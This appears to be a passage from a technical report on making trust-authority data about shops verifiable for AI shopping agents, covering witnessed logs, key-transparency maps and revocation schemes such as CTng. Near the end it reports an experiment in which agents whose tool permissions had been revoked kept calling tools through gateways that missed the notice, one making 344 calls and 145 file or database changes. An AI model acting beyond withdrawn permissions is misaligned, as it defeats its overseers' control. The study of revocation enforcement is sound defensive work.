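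The team then built ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device with open-source hardware and software. Its firmware versions are recorded in a log, so outsiders can check what code the devices run. Transparency.dev counted 15 devices, held by trusted custodians. This makes it harder to tamper with all of them at once. But Transparency.dev acknowledges in the same post that the whole network depends on the reputation of the TrustFabric team, so for an agent worried about pressure on Google, the 15 devices are close to a single witness.

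The Witness Network, a newer project, publishes central lists of logs that witnesses load automatically, which solves the problem of outdated lists. Sigsum's installation software now supports such lists. To register his keyserver, Valsorda submitted the log's public key, a contact address and a limit of 1,440 requests a day. Several witnesses then began to accept the log without a separate agreement.

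In April 2026 Google was running one witness for development, which it warned people not to rely on, and one for staging, the last stage of testing before full operation. It was still preparing a production witness. In the second half of the year, IPng Networks, which also runs Certificate Transparency logs, had a testing witness and a staging witness, and was still building a production witness with no launch date. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that the staging witness it offers runs the latest development software and has "decent odds of encountering bugs", and that nobody is on call if it fails.

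All three witnesses behind Valsorda's keyserver are development or staging systems. Sigsum's three are production witnesses that people already rely on. Users of the program age can verify its recent releases under Sigsum's production policy, which accepts two logs. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad run those logs and also operate two of the three witnesses.

Witnessing is less established in other large logs. Sigstore runs Rekor, a public log of software signatures. When Sigstore released the second version for general use in late 2025, it announced in *Rekor v2 GA* that built-in witnessing would follow "soon". For website certificates, the IETF's March 2026 draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates*, includes cosignatures by the certificate authority or other parties.

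Witnesses add little delay. Valsorda's server contacts all three witnesses in parallel and publishes the checkpoint once two reply, which takes less than a second. Rekor's new version takes a few seconds to confirm an entry because it collects requests into batches. Sigstore chose this delay partly to make witnessing possible, since one round of cosignatures can then cover many entries.

Capacity is not a problem either. IPng Networks tested its staging witness at 600 requests a second and with 50,000 logs. An authority that records 100,000 status changes a year would need about 274 checkpoints a day even if it published each change separately. That is well below the limit Valsorda set for his small keyserver.

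A witness's availability is easier to test than its honesty. Geomys' public service *Witness Uptime Monitoring* submits a fixed checkpoint with one entry to a witness and checks that a fresh, valid cosignature comes back. A witness that signed everything without checking would pass this test. A stricter test would also submit a conflicting checkpoint from a log set up for testing and confirm that the witness refuses to cosign it.

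## How can an agent check that it holds the latest status?

An inclusion proof for a status stays valid after the authority publishes a different status. In the example log, the authority revokes the laptop shop on Friday in the third entry. On Sunday, a dishonest authority can still send agent A the second entry, "verified", with a correct inclusion proof, *(L₁, N₃₄)*, and a checkpoint that every witness has cosigned. A cannot tell from these that the third entry exists.

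A log stores entries in order of arrival, so A would have to read everything after the second entry to rule out a later one about the shop, such as a revocation. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) notes that nobody can search such a log efficiently without downloading all of it. With 100,000 status changes a year, A would have to download about 0.1 GB for each year since the second entry. A needs a second structure that is sorted by shop.

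### Looking up a shop in a verifiable map

A verifiable map is a table with a single hash that covers all its contents. Anyone who has this hash can check a server's proof of what the table contains for a given name, or that it has no entry for that name.

The usual construction is a prefix tree. Each shop has an index, a string of bits computed from its name, for example by hashing its domain name. The bits give directions from the root of the tree: left for 0, right for 1. A shop's leaf sits at the first point on its path that it shares with no other shop. Real indexes have 256 bits, but four are enough for an example:

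| Shop | Index | Status | Leaf hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book shop | 0010 | verified | *B* |
| Laptop shop | 0111 | verified | *L* |
| Travel agency | 1001 | verified | *T* |
| Shoe shop | 1010 | lapsed | *S* |

```
             M
          /     \
       N0         N1
      /  \       /  \
     B    L    N10   0
              /   \
             T     S
```

Leaving aside the parts that hide names and values, McMillion and Linker compute the hashes as follows:

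*leaf = H(0x02 ‖ index ‖ value)* and *pair(x, y) = H(0x03 ‖ x ‖ y)*.

If a node has only one child, a string of zero bytes takes the place of the missing child. In the example this happens at 11, because no shop's index begins with those bits.

To prove that the laptop shop is verified, the server sends the status and the hashes *(B, N₁)*. The agent computes *L* from the shop's index and status, then *N₀ = pair(B, L)* and *M = pair(N₀, N₁)*. It then compares *M* with the root hash it already has.

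If a shop is not in the table, its place in the tree is either empty or holds another shop's leaf. A camera shop with the index 1101 would belong at 11, which is empty. The server sends *(N₁₀, N₀)*, and the agent checks that *pair(N₀, pair(N₁₀, 0))* equals *M*. A garden shop with the index 0001 would belong at 00, but the book shop's leaf is there. The server sends the book shop's index and value together with *(L, N₁)*. The agent recomputes *M* and sees that the leaf belongs to another index. If the garden shop were in the table, the tree would branch at 00 to separate the two shops, so there would be no leaf there.

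A server cannot prove under one root that the same index is both present and absent, or that it has two different values, without finding two inputs with the same hash. It could hide a second entry for the laptop shop elsewhere in the tree, but no agent would look there. For 50,000 shops, a path has about 17 steps, so a proof takes roughly 540 bytes. Proofs work the same way in a sparse Merkle tree, a closely related structure that reserves a place for every possible index and leaves almost all of them empty.

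### Putting the tables in order

The hash *M* fixes the contents of one table, but the agent also needs to know whether that table is current. A prefix tree depends only on its present contents, a property McMillion and Linker call history independence. Suppose the authority revokes the laptop shop on Friday, restores it on Monday and changes nothing else. Monday's table then has the same hash as Thursday's, so an agent that compares the two hashes can't detect the revocation.

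The operator therefore records each new root hash and the time in an append-only log. Consistency proofs and witnesses work as before. An agent receives the shop's status, the path to the table's root, an inclusion proof for that root in the log, and a checkpoint. The checkpoint gives the number of entries in the log, so the agent can tell that the root is the last entry. Two agents with the same checkpoint must find the same status for the shop.

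*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system of this kind for exposing messaging providers that hand out false public keys. Each signed root contains the hash of the previous one. Each user's software looks up that user's entry in every new table and raises an alarm if the key has changed unexpectedly. Melara and colleagues estimate that each user would download 17.6 kB a day if the provider had about four billion users and issued a new table every hour.

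The email company Proton regards CONIKS as the first design for what is now called key transparency and names SEEMless and Parakeet among its successors. According to *DKVE* (2026), the server in all three answers a lookup with the key and a proof of presence or absence, and the user's software checks the proof against the latest signed root.

With CONIKS, the shop would detect a weekend revocation only if it checked the weekend's tables. If it checked only Monday's, it would see "verified" and miss the revocation. It could check the missed tables later, but with hourly tables that would take about 70 proofs for one weekend.

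### Numbering the versions

The IETF's current design for key transparency keeps earlier values in the table. Its two main documents are McMillion and Linker's protocol, which builds on a 2021 design called Merkle², and McMillion (2026), in *Key Transparency Architecture*, which sets out who does what. The table maps each name and version number to a value, and every change adds a version. The laptop shop would have three:

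| Version | Added | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wednesday | verified |
| 1 | Friday | revoked |
| 2 | Monday | verified |

The index depends on both the name and the version number, so the three entries are in unrelated parts of the tree. An agent that wants the latest status must therefore verify that version 2 exists and that no higher version does.

A proof that one version is present and the next is absent doesn't show that an agent holds the latest status, because the authority may have skipped a version. Suppose it entered versions 0 and 2 but left out version 1. From the same table, it could prove to agent A that 0 is present and 1 absent, and to agent B that 2 is present and 3 absent. A would believe that version 0 was the latest, and B that version 2 was.

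McMillion and Linker prevent this with a fixed sequence of lookups, the binary ladder. It starts with versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on, each one less than a power of two, and continues until a version is missing. It then searches between the last version found and the missing one, halving the gap each time. For the laptop shop, the ladder looks like this:

1. Version 0 is present.
2. Version 1 is present.
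3. Version 3 is absent.
4. Version 2 is present, so it is the latest.

If the authority had left out version 1, the ladder would have stopped there for both agents, and nobody would have accepted version 2. An authority also cannot skip version 3 and show someone a version 4, because the ladder for version 4 includes version 3. Each table therefore allows only one version to be the latest.

The ladder stays short even if a shop's entry changes often. If the authority stored the shop's rating in that entry and updated it daily, the entry would reach version 365 after a year, and the ladder would have 18 steps. But the shop would have to examine a new version every day and could more easily overlook a revocation, so it is better to keep ratings in a separate entry.

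### Searching the log of tables

Checking only the newest table protects an agent from contradictory answers within that table, but not from a status that the authority adds briefly and then deletes. To guard against this, McMillion and Linker have agents and shops check some of the same tables. The log's operator sets a monitoring window, for example one day, and a fixed rule picks about one log entry per window, called a distinguished entry. The rule uses only the entries' positions and timestamps, so everyone with the same log picks the same entries, and each one remains distinguished permanently.

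McMillion and Linker work through a log with 13 entries, numbered 0 to 12, in which entry 11 is the latest distinguished one. If the name in their example were the laptop shop, the search would run as follows:

1. The agent tells the server the size of the last log it saw, and the server proves that the current log extends it.
2. The server claims that version 2 is the latest and supplies the four-step ladder from entry 11's table.
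3. From entry 12's table, it supplies only the proof that version 3 is absent. It has already shown the other versions in an earlier entry.
4. The agent computes the root hashes of both tables, combines them with the timestamps and the remaining hashes into the root of the log, and checks the signature on it.

Even in a long log, the agent needs ladders only from entries on its search path, which skips most of the log. In a log with 50 entries, the full path is entries 31, 47 and 49, and the agent starts at the latest distinguished entry on that path.

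The authority can still try to keep an agent on an old log that ends before the revocation. The log's configuration therefore limits how far the newest entry's timestamp may lag behind the agent's clock. If the limit is one hour, an authority can hide a revocation for about an hour, whereas the signed answer about the laptop shop remained valid for 14 hours. The agent can only confirm the latest status as of some recent moment, and even a log with little activity needs new entries to stay within the limit.

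A proof of absence could also replace the unsigned "not found" that #trstd agents have to interpret. McMillion and Linker's IETF draft doesn't yet define a format for reporting a missing name, because they expect it to be of little use. Clients must reject any such answer unless they have adopted a documented extension. A trust authority would have to write that extension, since a shop can lose a sale when an agent receives "not found".

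The design is not final. The IETF's steering group had the architecture document on its agenda for 3 December 2026, while the working group was still revising the protocol. Slides from an IETF meeting in March list published code, including a server and a client from the messaging service Signal. Formal analysis is further behind. In March, Linker (2026) reported in *Key Transparency Verification Update* that a master's student had verified a simplified search for the latest version, with all clients querying the same state of the log. The monitoring rules had not yet been analysed.

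### The shop watches its own entry

In key transparency, the owner of an entry judges whether a change to it is right. In messaging, the owner is the user, who normally initiates every key change. A shop doesn't change its own trust status, but McMillion's definition of an owner also covers someone who must be informed of all changes, so a shop can own its entry too.

The owner has to check about once per monitoring window. The shop's software reports to the server which version it last saw and which distinguished entry it last checked. The server returns a ladder for every distinguished entry since then. The shop has nothing to do unless the version number has changed, in which case the software retrieves the new versions and the log entries in which they appeared.

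Suppose the shop last looked on Thursday, checks again on Monday evening, and finds that the latest version has risen from 0 to 2. Version 1 contains Friday's revocation, so the shop learns that it was revoked and roughly when, even though its status is back to "verified". The authority can no longer revoke a status silently, because agents accept only what is in the table, and the shop reads the same table.

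The authority might try to delete the evidence before the shop looks. On Tuesday it adds version 3, "revoked", in entry 12 and shows it to agent B, which buys elsewhere. In entry 13 it removes version 3 again. When the shop checks the next distinguished entry, it finds version 2 and no sign of a revocation. Witnesses would not notice either, because the log of root hashes has only grown and they don't check whether each table preserves the contents of the previous one. McMillion and Linker point out that a prefix tree has no efficient proof that the contents were preserved.

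Another party must therefore ensure that every version is kept until the shop has had a chance to see it. The IETF design offers three ways to do this.

### Whom does each arrangement require one to trust?

| Arrangement | Who runs the log | Who catches a deleted version | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact monitoring | the authority | the agents that saw it | agents check back, and can detect a split view |
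| Third-party auditing | the authority | an auditor that checks every change | authority and auditor don't collude |
| Third-party management | an outside manager | the manager, which publishes all changes | authority and manager don't collude |

Under contact monitoring, agent B would have to return after the next distinguished entry and ask for proof that version 3 still existed. The authority could not supply it, so B would detect the deletion. This arrangement needs no outside organisation, but the agents must do the checking themselves. To detect a split view, they must also compare checkpoints with one another or fetch them anonymously, which browsers never managed on a large scale. A shopping agent that B's user started for one purchase may no longer exist the next day. The company that runs it could follow up for all its agents if it stores what they saw.

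With third-party auditing, the authority sends an auditor every addition and removal. The auditor recomputes both trees and signs the result only if each removed version had first appeared in a distinguished entry, so it would refuse to sign entry 13. An auditor does considerably more work than a witness because it has to process every change. Auditors usually work in the background, so their signatures may lag behind the log by up to a set maximum. An agent that keeps no records can be deceived about versions newer than that maximum lag.

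McMillion suggests that applications might not rely on very recent versions. For trust data, this is sensible for a "verified" status but dangerous for a "revoked" one, because a new revocation may be the only warning of a fraud. An agent could wait for the auditor before it accepts a new "verified" status and act on a new "revoked" status immediately. If a revocation were false, the shop would lose some sales until it or the auditor noticed the error.

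Under third-party management, the authority signs each new version and passes it to an outside manager, which runs the log and signs the checkpoints. An honest manager publishes everything the authority submits, so the shop will find any improper change. The manager can't invent a status if the authority is honest, because agents also check the authority's signature. The authority must make sure the manager doesn't keep two histories. The manager also generally learns everything the authority knows about lookups.

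McMillion recommends this arrangement for software that keeps little data between sessions, such as a web page, and many shopping agents fit that description. McMillion and Linker write that software that keeps no records at all generally gains nothing from the protocol over checking a signature from the operator and, where there is one, from the third party. For such an agent, the ladders and proofs are only as reliable as the organisations that signed the checkpoint, so most of its protection comes from the outside signature.

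An authority can reduce the risk of collusion by having several third parties sign jointly. McMillion requires at least a majority of them to sign for the signature to be valid. As with witnesses, a majority may be too few if one third party is dishonest.

### What goes unnoticed if the shop does not look

All three arrangements guarantee that the shop can see a false status, but none alerts the shop to it. McMillion states that an unauthorised change may stay undetected until the owner returns, or forever if the owner never does. A messaging app can check its user's entry in the background, but a small shop has no such app and may not know that the log exists. If the shop never checks, a false revocation can remain publicly visible for years while agents take their business elsewhere.

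Some shops will leave the checking to the authority's merchant software. That software could show "verified" whatever the table contained, so these shops need a monitor from someone else. McMillion warns that an operator who can distribute altered software to a user can defeat key transparency for that user entirely. Agents are less exposed to this risk than messaging users, since their software normally comes from an AI company, not the authority.

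Evidence may also disappear, because an operator can set a maximum lifetime for log entries to save storage. McMillion describes an owner who is offline for longer than this lifetime while someone inserts an unauthorised version and then replaces it. The unauthorised version may expire before the owner can see it. With a lifetime of 90 days, a shop that checks once a year could miss a two-week revocation. The lifetime is optional, and a trust log that grows by 100,000 changes a year could easily do without one.

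The name used to look up an entry matters just as much. McMillion describes a service in which people look up a username but the transparency log uses an internal number. If the operator translates one into the other without proof, it can substitute a different account, which McMillion considers equivalent to having no key transparency. A trust authority that indexed its table by identifiers it chose itself, such as #trstd's `entityId`, could let the shop monitor one entry and show agents another. If the table used the domain name, which both the shop and the agent already know, they would look up the same entry.

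An authority can also refuse to answer. McMillion advises users to treat a persistent inability to monitor their entry as if it were misconduct, and requires that owners always be able to monitor an entry while they own it. A trust authority would have to extend this right to shops it has expelled, and keep their entries marked "revoked" instead of deleting them, because otherwise the shops with the most reason to check would lose access.

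As with a plain log, the biggest gap is fraudulent shops that the authority falsely lists as "verified", because those shops won't report a status that benefits them. The auditor won't catch them either, because it checks only how the table changes, not whether a shop deserves its status. A verifiable map does force the authority to show everyone the same false status, so a regulator or consumer group that looks up the shop can challenge it. In the IETF design, however, the operator decides who may look up which names. This protects messaging users' contacts, but a trust log would have to let outsiders look up every shop.

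## How can a revocation reach every agent alike?

When an authority honestly revokes a shop's status, every agent needs to stop relying on that status within a known time. A dishonest authority must not be able to tell some agents about a revocation and hide it from others. Certificate authorities have to revoke a website's certificate when, for example, someone steals its private key, so they have faced both problems for decades, but none of their usual methods solves both.

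### The usual methods and how they fail

The simplest way to revoke signed data is to have it expire soon and stop renewing it. #trstd relies on this method, and its documentation includes an answer valid for 24 hours. If the authority signs a "verified" answer for a shop at 9:00 on Monday and revokes the status at 9:05, agents and caches can keep using the answer and passing it on until 9:00 on Tuesday. If answers lasted an hour, this one would expire at 10:00 on Monday. But agents would have to fetch answers up to 24 times as often, and a two-hour outage at the authority would leave them without a valid answer about any shop.

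McMillion, O'Brien and Jackson (2025), in *Reliable Transparency and Revocation Mechanisms*, describe the same conflict for websites. If revoking means not renewing, a long outage at a certificate authority revokes everything it has issued. Such schemes have therefore allowed for the longest conceivable outage, typically at least a week, so revocation is slow. The maximum lifetime of a website certificate is due to fall from 398 days in 2025 to 47 days in 2029. McMillion and colleagues consider even 47 days too long without another way to revoke. A seven-day limit would require issuing about 56 times as many certificates as in 2025. A short lifetime also doesn't restrain a dishonest authority, which can sign a fresh "verified" for one agent every hour.

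An authority can instead publish a signed list of everything it has revoked. A browser must then download the whole list to check one certificate. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig, 2016) cites a three-month study in which only 86.1% of the addresses for such lists were available. It also points out that an authority can give a single certificate its own list address, so anyone who fetches that list is probably visiting that certificate's website. An authority can also sign two different lists and give them to different browsers.

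With an online status query, the browser asks the authority about a single certificate. The authority learns what the user is looking at and can tailor its reply, and an attacker can block the query. #trstd's interface works the same way and has the same weaknesses. In an example by Kong and colleagues, a thief has copied a website's private key, and the authority has honestly revoked the certificate. The thief intercepts the user's connection and blocks the query. The browser times out and accepts the certificate anyway, which engineers call failing open or soft failure. A #trstd agent whose query is blocked records "trust unknown", but it loses the protection if it then buys anyway.

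Replies to status queries can also be old. According to Korzhitskii, Nemec and Carlsson in *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency*, the industry's rules allow replies to be valid for 8 hours to 10 days, and an authority may take up to four days to update the longest-lived ones. A "good" and a "revoked" reply about the same certificate can therefore both be valid at once without any misconduct.

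Many programs skip revocation checks. In *Let's Revoke*, Smith, Dickinson and Seamons attribute this to the burden of checking, the loss of privacy and the need for new infrastructure. According to their 2020 conference slides, no mobile browser checked for revocation. The slides also report that the share of revoked certificates rose to 11% after Heartbleed, a 2014 software flaw that exposed many private keys. This increase cost the internet company Cloudflare an extra $400,000 a month.

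Browser vendors responded by collecting revocations themselves and sending them out with software updates. Attackers can't easily block these lists, but users have to trust the vendor's selection. One study cited by Szalachowski and colleagues found that Chrome's list contained only 0.35% of all revoked certificates.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a forthcoming standard for digital credentials that was in the last stage of editing before publication in November 2026. The format is designed for signed web tokens and mobile identity documents, among others. Each credential has a numbered position in a list of statuses. A verifier downloads the whole list and reads that position, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the verifier is checking. According to the IETF, the list should scale to millions of tokens and work offline, and the issuer can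 state how many seconds a verifier may store it before fetching a new copy. If the issuer allows a day, a verifier can accept a revoked credential for up to a day. The signature on the list shows who issued it, but not that every verifier received the same list.

### Proposals to log revocations

*Revocation Transparency* (Laurie and Kasper, 2012) proposed doing for revocations what Certificate Transparency does for certificates. Every possible certificate has a place in a sparse Merkle tree, with the value 1 if its issuer has revoked it and 0 otherwise. Whenever a value changes, the operator publishes the hashes along the path from that place to the root. Monitors can then check that these hashes produce the old root when combined with the old value, and the new root when combined with the new value, without downloading the whole list.

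Laurie and Kasper also found that an operator can deceive one victim by creating a version of the tree in which a revoked certificate is valid again, showing it to the victim, and then changing the tree back. The final root matches the one everyone else has, and both changes come with correct proofs. To prevent this, the operator has to enter every new root in an append-only log, as in the IETF's design for key transparency. In the message announcing the idea, which Hodges (2012) forwarded in *fyi*, Laurie wrote that he and Kasper had no plans to implement it.

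PKISN puts certificates and revocations in the same log. A proof that a certificate is in the log must also include any revocations of it, so an authority can't distribute two different lists. Szalachowski and colleagues mainly wanted to limit the damage caused by revoking a widely used key, a problem that also affects #trstd. In March 2013, a single GoDaddy key had signed 26% of all valid website certificates. If someone had stolen that key, revoking it would have cut off a quarter of all secure websites. A trust authority that signs everything with one key is in a worse position, because revoking the key invalidates its answers about every shop.

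PKISN lets an authority revoke its key from a certain moment onwards, so that only certificates logged before that moment remain valid. Validity depends on when the log received a certificate, because a thief could put any date on a forged one. The authority signs the revocation with a separate key that it keeps offline. A trust authority that logged its status changes could use the same rule to preserve every status logged before its key was stolen.

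Korzhitskii and colleagues wanted to use the logs that already exist. To revoke a certificate, its owner or issuer submits a postcertificate, which is a copy of the certificate with an added field that makes browsers reject it. The issuer must watch the logs and change the certificate's status within a fixed time. This makes three kinds of misconduct provable:

- The issuer fails to update the status in time.
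- It still gives out a wrong status after the deadline.
- It signs a "revoked" status before anyone has logged a postcertificate.

The last of these is silent revocation. To prove it, the accuser presents the signed status and the complete contents of every trusted log up to the end of the merge delay, which show that no earlier request exists. A trust authority could similarly commit never to sign "revoked" before logging the revocation. Agent B's stored answer would then be enough to expose a breach if B shared it. The authority could still avoid leaving evidence by sending B an unsigned error.

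The rule would also delay revocations slightly, because the authority would have to wait for the log. In June 2021, Korzhitskii and colleagues submitted 16,000 certificates to 45 Certificate Transparency logs. The median delay before a submission appeared was 6.4 minutes and the longest was 13 hours.

In 2022 they wrote that nobody had adopted any protocol for revocation transparency. McMillion and colleagues tried again in 2025, and although their draft expired that December, its main argument still holds. Proving that an authority has not revoked something requires knowing every revocation it has issued. If the authority supplies this information outside a transparency system, it can carry out a Zombie certificate attack without anyone ever finding out.

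### How CTng packs revocations into one signed hash

In CTng, designed by Kong and colleagues, independent monitors compare every issuer's revocations before any browser relies on them. CTng uses the bit vector from *Let's Revoke*. The issuer numbers its certificates in order, and a certificate's number is the position of its bit.

At the end of each period, the issuer compares the new vector with the previous one. With six shops instead of certificates, and the laptop shop in third place, Friday's revocation would look like this:

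```
previous vector   010000
new vector        011000
difference        001000
```

In the difference, a 1 marks every position that has changed. The issuer *I* then signs

*(p, I, h(V), h(D))*,

where *p* is the period number, *V* the new vector, *D* the difference and *h* a hash function. It sends this signed hash to all the monitors, together with the difference itself. Since few certificates change in any one period, the difference consists almost entirely of zeros and compresses well.

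A browser keeps a copy of each issuer's vector and updates it with the differences. When it connects to a website, it looks up the position given in the certificate in its own copy. The lookup needs no network request, so it doesn't reveal which website the browser is visiting, and nobody can block the check at that moment.

### From the first message to a joint signature

The monitors' procedure depends on three limits. Δcom is the longest time a message between two honest parties can take. Δclk is the most any clock can differ from the true time. The diameter *dM* is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one monitor to another. In the examples below, Δcom is 10 seconds, Δclk is 1 second and *dM* is 2.

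For each issuer and period, a monitor passes through these states:

1. **Init.** The monitor waits for the issuer's signed hash for at most Δcom + 4Δclk, or 14 seconds. It forwards the first valid one it receives, whether from the issuer or from another monitor, to the other monitors.
2. **Precommit.** It waits another 2·*dM*·Δcom, or 40 seconds, to see whether a conflicting hash arrives. During this time it also needs to receive the difference and check it against the hash.
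3. **Postcommit.** If it has found no conflict, it signs the hash and sends its signature to the other monitors.
4. **Done.** It has collected *f* + 1 signatures, where *f* is the largest number of corrupt monitors the design tolerates. These combine into one joint signature, which browsers can check with a single public key.

The monitor enters a fifth state, proof of misbehaviour, if it obtains two conflicting hashes signed by the issuer for the same period, or if *f* + 1 monitors sign an accusation that the hash or the difference never arrived. Either can happen even after the monitor has reached Done.

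Browsers act on two conflicting hashes only if *f* + 1 monitors have also signed a statement that the issuer misbehaved. Otherwise a corrupt monitor could show this proof of equivocation to only one browser, which would then reject an issuer that the others still accepted.

Each period, the browser fetches the results from any monitor or from a cache, since the joint signature protects them wherever they come from. It must receive either a jointly signed hash or a proof of misbehaviour for every issuer it knows. If it receives neither for some issuer, it tries another monitor, and after at most *f* failed attempts it reaches an honest one. A monitor therefore can't hide a revocation by leaving it out.

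### Why *f* + 1 signatures are enough

CTng needs at least 2*f* + 1 monitors, where *f* is the number of corrupt monitors. With eight corrupt monitors, it needs 17 monitors and nine signatures. Witnesses that sign as soon as they have checked a log would need 13 signatures out of 17 to rule out a split view.

CTng can manage with nine because its monitors forward what they receive and wait before they sign. Suppose all 17 monitors are directly connected, so the wait is 20 seconds, and A is the first honest monitor to receive anything:

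1. At second 0, A receives a hash from the issuer and forwards it.
2. By second 10, every other honest monitor has A's hash.
3. If an honest monitor B received a different hash first, it must have done so before second 10. B also forwarded its hash immediately, so A has it by second 20.
4. Both now hold two conflicting hashes and neither signs.

If the issuer sends its second version later than this, every monitor it reaches already has A's hash and recognises the conflict. A may still sign the first version, but no honest monitor signs the second. The eight corrupt monitors can supply only eight of the nine signatures needed. The nine honest monitors can complete a joint signature on their own, so the corrupt ones can't block it by refusing to sign.

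The argument fails if messages take longer than the design allows. Suppose an attacker cuts the connections between A and B for half a minute. Both finish waiting without learning of a conflict and sign different versions, and the corrupt monitors bring each version to nine signatures. The conflict is discovered when the connections return, but by then browsers may have acted on either version.

A larger quorum avoids this dependence on timing. *TLS Extension for Distributed Revocation Ledger (DRL) Stapling* (Premont and Afifi, 2026) proposes that certificate authorities maintain a joint table of revocations, signed by 2*f* + 1 out of 3*f* + 1 members. For eight corrupt members, that means 17 signatures out of 25. This meets the quorum condition for ordinary witnesses, so it rules out two signed versions however slow the network is. It requires eight more participants and eight more signatures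 than CTng. The paper leaves open how such a group would form and who would be liable for it.

### How long a revocation takes

Kong and colleagues prove that once an honest issuer has revoked a certificate, every honest browser rejects it after at most

2·MMD + 4·Δclk + (3 + 3·*dM*)·Δcom.

MMD stands for the maximum merge delay, which in CTng is the length of a period. With a period of one hour and the limits used above, this gives

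2 · 3,600 + 4 · 1 + (3 + 6) · 10 = 7,294 seconds,

or about two hours and two minutes. The delay builds up as follows:

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The issuer waits for the end of the period | 3,600 s |
| Its message reaches the monitors | 10 s |
| The monitors wait for conflicting hashes | 40 s |
| They exchange signatures | 20 s |
| The browser waits until its next update | 3,600 s |
| It requests and receives the update | 20 s |
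| Allowance for inaccurate clocks | 4 s |

The two periods account for almost 99% of the total. With a ten-minute period, the limit would be 1,294 seconds, or less than 22 minutes. With a one-day period, it would be just over two days, longer than the life of the #trstd answer in the opening example.

The bound applies only to an honest issuer. A dishonest one can delay a revocation indefinitely, but it has to delay it for everyone. Browsers still don't all receive a revocation at the same moment, because they fetch updates at different times. Two agents that disagree can compare period numbers to find out whether one simply has an older update.

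### What the tests measured

Kong and colleagues built a prototype and ran it on virtual machines with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory each. The standard set-up had 32 monitors, eight logs, a ten-minute period and 400,000 new certificates an hour, roughly the worldwide rate in December 2024. They measured the time until the last honest monitor finished, which is also the shortest period the system could support.

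In the standard set-up, which tolerates three corrupt monitors, this took 32.77 seconds. Going from eight monitors to 32 made no noticeable difference. Tolerating eight corrupt monitors raised the time to 67.11 seconds, but erasure coding reduced it to 34.51 seconds. In erasure coding, the sender divides the data into pieces and adds spare ones, so that a monitor can rebuild everything from about half of them. Each monitor then receives only one piece from the sender and gets the rest from the other monitors. With three times as many certificates, the process took 77.04 seconds.

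Almost all of this work comes from distributing new certificates, and Kong and colleagues describe the work that revocations add as negligible. With a one-day period and 1% of certificates revoked, a browser would download 249 kB a day to cover every revocation. Chrome's list uses about as much data but covers only 2% of certificates.

These results show that the monitors can work quickly enough, but the tests used synthetic data on a testbed. Kong and colleagues have not yet tested the system between distant locations with real traffic, where the limit on message delay matters most. They also describe their security arguments as intuitive and leave a complete formal proof to future work.

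They rate CTng against the arrangements already in use as follows:

| Arrangement | An honest issuer's revocation takes effect everywhere | Everyone sees the same status | Visits stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation lists | no | no | yes |
| Online status queries | no | no | no |
| Certificate Transparency alone | no | no | no |
| Certificate Transparency with vendors' lists | yes | no | yes |
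| The same, with Chrome's checks on logs | yes | no | mostly |
| CTng | yes | yes | yes |

Two of these ratings are too generous to existing methods. Kong and colleagues rate vendors' lists as guaranteeing revocation, but write elsewhere in the paper that these lists cover only a small subset of certificates. They also rate ordinary revocation lists as private, although an authority can identify visitors by giving a certificate its own list. Neither point affects the middle column, but CTng is the only one of the six methods that nobody has deployed.

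### One authority and a few monitors

A trust authority such as Trusted Shops could use the same method on a much smaller scale. #trstd has four statuses, so each shop would need two bits, and a vector for 50,000 shops would take 12.5 kB. Agents could download the whole vector every hour instead of tracking differences. An answer valid for a day would then do less harm, because an agent would use the answer's ratings and certifications only if the current vector still listed the shop as verified.

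If two signatures are required, three monitors would be enough to withstand one corrupt monitor, whereas three ordinary witnesses could not withstand even one corrupt witness. An AI company, a merchants' association and a consumer group could each run a monitor. But if two of them cooperated with the authority, they could sign a separate vector for every agent, so the choice of monitors would matter more than in a group of 17.

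Trust data would also require changes to the design:

- **Public numbering.** In CTng, a certificate contains its own position in the vector. A shop has no such certificate, so the authority could tell A that the laptop shop is number 3 and B that it is number 5. Both would have the same vector but read different statuses. The monitors would therefore also have to sign the list that assigns numbers to domain names.
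- **Reversible revocations.** A CTng browser only ever adds revocations to its copy, because a revoked certificate stays revoked. Premont and Afifi's ledger makes revocations permanent too. A shop can recover its status, so agents would have to switch a bit back when the difference marks it again.
- **A record for the shops.** Monitors would have to keep the old vectors and notify a shop when its status changes. A shop revoked on Friday and restored on Monday would then find out. If the authority revoked and restored it within the same hour, the vectors would show no change, but agents that rely on them would not have acted on the revocation either.

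The hardest question is what agents should do after a proof of misbehaviour. A browser that stops trusting one certificate authority can still use websites certified by others. If agents stop trusting #trstd's only authority, they lose their information about every shop. This could happen even if the authority is honest, since CTng's monitors would start to accuse it if its hourly message had not arrived after 14 seconds. With a single authority, it would be better to treat a missing message differently from conflicting signed vectors. Agents could wait or record "trust unknown" when a message is missing, and remove the authority only if it had signed two conflicting vectors.

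### When a revocation arrives but nothing happens

A revocation protects nobody until the software that controls purchases applies it, even if everyone has signed and received it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with AI agents whose permission to use certain tools had been withdrawn. The agents reached the tools through eight gateways, servers that check each request. Two receivers accepted revocation notices, and each passed them to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

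Both receivers confirmed and stored the notice, so the sender could reasonably think the revocation was complete. But the four cut-off gateways still accepted requests, and 112 of 225 tool calls took effect in each of the 30 rounds. That share results from how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways and doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. In a further test, an agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. The gateways refused all 31 of its later calls when the notice had reached them, but when it hadn't, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or database records 145 times.

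Liu and colleagues conclude that the sender should ask each gateway for confirmation and check separately that the forbidden actions have stopped. A company that distributes trust data to thousands of shopping agents would face the same problem if one of its internal caches stopped updating.

Numbered periods would make such a failure easier to notice. The gateways in the experiment received a message only when something had changed, so they couldn't tell a lost notice from no change. An agent that expects a new vector every hour can tell when one is missing and postpone the purchase. If it buys anyway, it fails open, like the browsers that ignored a blocked status query.

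## What must an agent store, reveal and wait for?

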